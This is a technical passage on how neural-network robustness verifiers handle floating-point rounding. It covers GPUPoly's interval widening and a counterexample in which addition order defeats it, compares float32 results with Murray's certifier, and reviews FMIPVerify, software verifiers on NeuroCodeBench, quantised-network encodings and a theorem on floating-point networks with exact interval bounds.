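Three bound-propagation methods in the ERAN toolkit account for rounding in the network: DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly's handling of rounding, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021), follows a 2004 method by Antoine Miné for analysing floating-point programs. The method treats a rounded result as the exact result plus a small interval of possible errors.

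To illustrate the procedure with one neuron, suppose that numbers have only three significant decimal digits, so 5.6088 rounds to 5.61. The neuron adds 1.23·z₁ and 7.89·z₂, where z₁ lies in [4.56, 4.57] and z₂ in [1.11, 1.12].

1. GPUPoly rounds each end of each product to the nearest number and then moves it outwards to the next one. The lower end of the first product goes from 5.6088 to 5.61 and then to 5.60, and the upper end goes from 5.6211 to 5.62 and then to 5.63. The second product becomes [8.75, 8.85].
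2. It adds the products, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The lower end is 5.60 + 8.75 = 14.35, which becomes 14.3. The upper end is 5.63 + 8.85 = 14.48, which becomes 14.5.

The neuron's exact output lies between about 14.37 and 14.46. At the largest inputs, however, the running network adds 5.62 and 8.84 and rounds the result to 14.5, which is outside the exact range but inside GPUPoly's interval of [14.3, 14.5].

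Storing every coefficient as an interval doubles the memory that GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the number of operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own routines. GPUPoly can still prove robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

### Does the widening cover every order of addition?

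Müller and colleagues claim that GPUPoly's bounds contain every result the network could produce under any rounding mode and any order of operations. Outward rounding alone covers only a network that adds in the same order as the verifier. The extra step outwards for each product is supposed to cover the other orders.

The sum of 2²⁴ and nine 1s, for which DeepZ's bounds can be wrong, can also make GPUPoly's bounds wrong when both GPUPoly and the network use float32. If these numbers are a neuron's products, GPUPoly lowers each to the next float32 value, which gives 2²⁴ − 1 and nine numbers just below 1. If it adds the nine small numbers first, it gets slightly less than 9. Adding 2²⁴ − 1 then gives slightly less than 2²⁴ + 8, which it rounds down to 2²⁴ + 6. But a network that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time stays at 2²⁴, which is below GPUPoly's lower bound.

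The widening can be too small because it depends only on the size of each product, while the rounding error of an addition depends on the size of the running total. Szász and colleagues were therefore right to reject the claim that ERAN is sound in unpredictable environments. The dot-product bound γₙ avoids this problem. Murray takes the claim about other orders as given, since his comparison doesn't depend on it.

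New verifiers may solve this problem. Continental (2026), a car-parts manufacturer, announced two, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are designed to account for the non-associativity of floating-point addition. The announcement gives no measurements of their speed or precision.

GPUPoly can run its analysis in float64 to certify a float64 network, or in float32 to certify a float32 network. According to Murray, ERAN always selects float64. Running ERAN in the usual way on a float32 network therefore produces certificates for a float64 version of that network.

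### What the widening costs in float32

GPUPoly bounds a margin by back-substitution. It starts with the margin as a linear expression in the last layer's inputs, replaces each of these with its linear bounds, and continues until only the network's inputs are left. In the toy network with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − 1), the two x₂ terms cancel when both ReLUs are active, which leaves a margin of x₁ + 1. If GPUPoly widens the products in float32, however, the coefficient of x₂ becomes an interval of about ±1.8 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.

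This is harmless in such a small network. In a deep network, each further substitution multiplies the widths of these intervals by the absolute values of the weights and adds new widening, so the widths accumulate even when the exact coefficients cancel from layer to layer.

Murray measured the effect on five of the networks on which he tested his own certifier. GPUPoly's float32 mode verified almost nothing on four of them. Much of this loss comes from the verifier's own float32 arithmetic, whose outward rounding also accumulates during back-substitution. He therefore built a more generous variant that runs the analysis in float64 and widens each product p by

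u·|p| + v,

where u is float32's unit roundoff and v is its smallest positive number. The variant makes no allowance for float32 rounding in the additions, so it isn't sound for float32. Its results are an optimistic estimate of what GPUPoly could achieve with this kind of widening.

| Dataset | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous variant | GPUPoly, float32 mode | Murray's certifier, float32 |
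|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

The figures are verified robust accuracies, and the last column is for Measured-Radii, the tightest version of Murray's certifier. The generous variant keeps 99.6% of GPUPoly's real-arithmetic result on MNIST, but only 1.3% to 70.0% on the other datasets. Murray's certifier keeps at least 98.3% of its own real-arithmetic result on four datasets and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

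On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly verifies more images than Murray's certifier in real arithmetic, because its bounds adapt to each input, while Murray's certifier uses a global Lipschitz constant. When rounding is taken into account, Murray's certifier verifies more, because GPUPoly computes its more precise bounds through a long chain of products, and each product adds rounding error.

Murray's certifier proves robustness to perturbations within a Euclidean ball, while GPUPoly proves it within a box that limits the change to each pixel value. Murray chose the largest box that fits inside the ball by dividing ε by the square root of the number of inputs. For MNIST, this reduces ε from 0.3 to about 0.0107. GPUPoly had the easier task because its set of perturbations was smaller.

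On the other hand, these networks suit Murray's certifier because they were trained to have small Lipschitz constants and wide margins in Euclidean distance. GPUPoly does much better on networks trained for its kind of analysis. In Müller and colleagues' evaluation, it verified 8,809 of 9,703 correctly classified MNIST images for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a convolutional network with 48,000 neurons. The low percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how GPUPoly performs in general. The drop between its real-arithmetic and float32 results is better evidence, because both results come from the same tool on the same networks.

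When GPUPoly allowed for rounding, it lost no certificates in float64 and all of them in float16, as Murray's certifier did. On three of the five networks, the generous variant's float16 bounds were too wide even to determine the class of an unperturbed image. GPUPoly was also slower. Its generous variant took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

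### Adding rounding to a solver's constraints

Floating-point rounding is hard to express as linear constraints for a mixed-integer solver because the spacing between floating-point numbers varies. An exact description would need a separate case for each range. FMIPVerify (Yang et al., 2024) replaces the floating-point results with real-valued intervals.

A simple version of this idea shows how it can work. Let s be the exact result of an operation and r the rounded one. If the verifier already knows that |s| is at most S, it can add the constraints

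s − (u·S + a) ≤ r ≤ s + (u·S + a),

where a allows for subnormal results. Both are linear in r and s, so the solver can handle them along with the usual constraints for ReLUs. Any proof then holds for every possible rounding within the interval, including the one that the computer performs.

But the solver can also assign r values that no computer would produce, so it may find a counterexample that doesn't exist in the running network. The method is therefore no longer complete for the floating-point program. The constraints also don't account for rounding in the solver itself, which caused MIPVerify to give wrong results. Tsao and Talbot's interval-based tool JET addresses that separate problem.

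If every operation has its own constraints, their number grows quickly. A layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons has about 100,000 multiplications and as many additions. Grouping operations, for instance with one interval per dot product, makes the problem smaller but the bounds looser. Murray, whose smallest network has 216,000 parameters, notes that Yang and colleagues tested FMIPVerify on networks about a tenth of the size of his, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

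### Verifying the network's code

The most literal approach is to translate the network into a C program and check it with a general-purpose software verifier. The verifier analyses the float32 operations the program performs, in the order it performs them. QNNVerifier, which Song, Manino and colleagues released in 2021, works this way. Some software verifiers turn the program into a logical formula and use an SMT solver to check whether any input can make the program reach an error.

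Manino and colleagues tested this approach on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. Each program limits the inputs, runs some neural network code and checks the result. For example, one program gives ReLU any non-positive number and checks that the output is 0. Another checks that SoftSign never decreases, which is false in float32. The set ranges from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

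The property holds in 450 of the programs and fails in 462, and the researchers worked out these answers in advance. For functions of one variable, they could test every float32 input. For other programs, they built the network so that the answer followed from its design.

The expected answers are not all equally certain. For one group of networks, the expected "safe" answers follow from a Lipschitz constant of 1 in real arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make the tightest of them wrong. The researchers also took 206 unsafe programs from the neural network verification competition, after dropping two whose known counterexamples all failed in the C version. The expected answers for the matching safe programs depend on proofs by verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

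Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Safe programs reported as unsafe | Unsafe programs reported as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything false. PeSCo's ten errors, all on whole networks, are worse because they are false proofs.

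The verifiers did best on single layers of at most ten values, where the average tool solved 42% of the problems. The average was below 10% for every group of whole networks. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 problems on Lipschitz networks. It proved safety only for the smallest networks, which have two layers of width four, and it only found counterexamples for wider ones. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning problems, and no other tool solved any. No tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities.

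### Mathematical functions in C

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax call functions such as the exponential from C's mathematical library, and many verifiers have no description of these functions. Without a description, a verifier has to allow for any return value, which may explain many of the false alarms.

Manino and colleagues added the source code of the MUSL and CORE-MATH libraries to the 180 programs that call such functions. With MUSL, CBMC's answers fell from 169 to 57 and Pinaka's from 127 to 58, but nearly all the lost answers were wrong. ESBMC's answers fell from 66 to 54 with MUSL and to 35 with CORE-MATH, probably because it had more code to analyse. With MUSL, CPAChecker's answers rose from 0 to 27 and PeSCo's from 3 to 37, but most of these answers were wrong.

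So the library code made two tools more trustworthy without letting them solve more problems. It also ties any proof to that library.

ESBMC has improved unevenly. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a faulty algorithm in the tool, and its wrong answers on the current problems fell from 295 to none in the 2024 version, which gave 162 correct answers. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones. The researchers all work on ESBMC, although they ran it unchanged for this comparison.

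### Quantised networks

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and internal values with numbers of a few bits, usually integers with a shared scale. Integers can be added in any order with the same result, unless a sum overflows. A quantised network still rounds when it scales a sum back to the smaller format, but its definition can specify exactly how. The network then computes the same function on every chip that follows the definition, so a verifier has only one function to analyse.

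A small example shows why certificates for the original network don't carry over to the quantised one. The original network has scores

y₁ = 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ and y₂ = 0.58x₁.

At the input (1, 1.6), class 1 wins by 0.2. The table gives the distance from this input to the nearest tie after rounding the weights to coarser values while keeping the rest of the arithmetic exact.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Margin y₁ − y₂ | Distance to the nearest tie |
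|---|---|---|
| not rounded | −0.28x₁ + 0.3x₂ | 0.49 |
| 1/2 | 0.5x₂ | 1.6 |
| 1/4 | −0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 0.42 |
| 1/8 | −0.375x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 0.055 |
| 1/16 | −0.25x₁ + 0.3125x₂ | 0.62 |

A certificate for the original network at ε = 0.4 is correct, but it is false for the version that uses multiples of 1/8, which assigns class 2 to the input (1, 1.4), 0.2 away from the certified input. The certificate becomes true again with either fewer or more bits. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that quantisation can create or destroy robustness, and that robustness does not change steadily with the number of bits.

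They verified quantised networks with an SMT solver that reasons about individual bits. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, use a mixed-integer solver instead. The main difficulty is the rescaling, which divides a whole number s by 2ᵏ and rounds the result to a whole number q. With halves rounded up, this is the same as requiring

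2ᵏ·q − 2ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ s ≤ 2ᵏ·q + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1.

For k = 3 and s = 20, the exact quotient is 2.5, and q = 3 is the only whole number that satisfies both inequalities. Linear constraints can describe this rounding exactly because quantised numbers are evenly spaced. FMIPVerify needs intervals because floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. On most of their benchmarks, Mistry and colleagues' method solved significantly more problems than the bit-level SMT methods and took about a tenth of the time on problems that both could solve.

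Another option is to prove that quantisation doesn't change the network's answers. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) developed CoMPAQt, which uses a mixed-integer solver to find the highest confidence the quantised network can have when it disagrees with the original. If the quantised network is more confident than that on an input, its answer must match the original's. Otherwise, CoMPAQt tries a network with more bits. The final answer always agrees with the original network's, and easy inputs need only low-precision arithmetic.

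This guarantee is that the combined system agrees with the original network, so a robustness certificate for the original would carry over. But Murray points out that such methods assume real arithmetic for both networks. The "floating-point network" whose answers they preserve is therefore the exact function defined by its weights, and running it in float32 may still give a different answer in a close case.

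### Floating-point networks with exact interval bounds

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that rounding doesn't limit what a provably robust network can compute, despite the poor results in low precision. For any function f with inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network for which simple interval analysis gives exact bounds. For any box of inputs, the computed interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of f on that box, after rounding f to the number format.

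The corresponding theorem for real arithmetic covers only continuous functions and gives approximate bounds. In floating point, f can be any function and the bounds can be exact, because there are only finitely many inputs.

The real-arithmetic proof can't simply be reused. One of its building blocks is the formula

½·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)),

which equals the smaller of x and y in exact arithmetic. In float32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻³⁰, both x + y and x − y round to 1, and the formula returns 0 instead of 2⁻³⁰.

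The new proof uses rounding to its advantage. It builds networks in which rounding errors collapse all the inputs below some threshold to one value and all those above it to another. These act as switches, and combining them gives a detector for any box of inputs. The theorem makes three demands on the activation function φ:

- φ returns exactly 0 for some input and a value of moderate size for another, which in float32 means between about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.25, and it stays between these two values for all inputs in between.
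- There are two neighbouring floating-point numbers at which φ takes different values, and no input on one side of this step gives a value that belongs on the other side.
- φ doesn't change too rapidly as the input moves away from that step.

Unlike the conditions behind Lipschitz certificates, these conditions allow φ(0) to be nonzero and φ to round. Hwang and colleagues show that ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, softplus, sigmoid and tanh all qualify if the software rounds them correctly. Sigmoid is never 0 in real arithmetic, but it rounds to 0 for very negative inputs. Even the identity function qualifies. A network with identity activations can compute only linear functions plus a constant in real arithmetic, but rounding errors make it nonlinear in floating point.

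The theorem assumes rounding to nearest and addition from left to right. Because the analysis and the network use the same format and order, the interval's endpoints don't need to be rounded outward. In the example with three decimal digits, rounding the endpoints as the network does gives [14.4, 14.5]. This interval excludes some exact outputs, such as 14.37, but contains every output the network can compute. If the network added in a different order, it might compute an output outside the interval.

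It follows that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a neural network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. Here, robust means that changing each input coordinate by up to a fixed amount never changes the predicted class. Hwang and colleagues were interested in this because ordinary networks classify over 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while they give a figure below 63% for the best provably robust networks. The theorem rules out one explanation for the gap, a basic limit on what provably robust floating-point networks can express.

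The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, so it doesn't show how to close the gap. Float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a network that reproduces an arbitrary function of even a few inputs would need an enormous number of weights. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training would find such a network, or that interval bounds would be tight for the networks that training does find.
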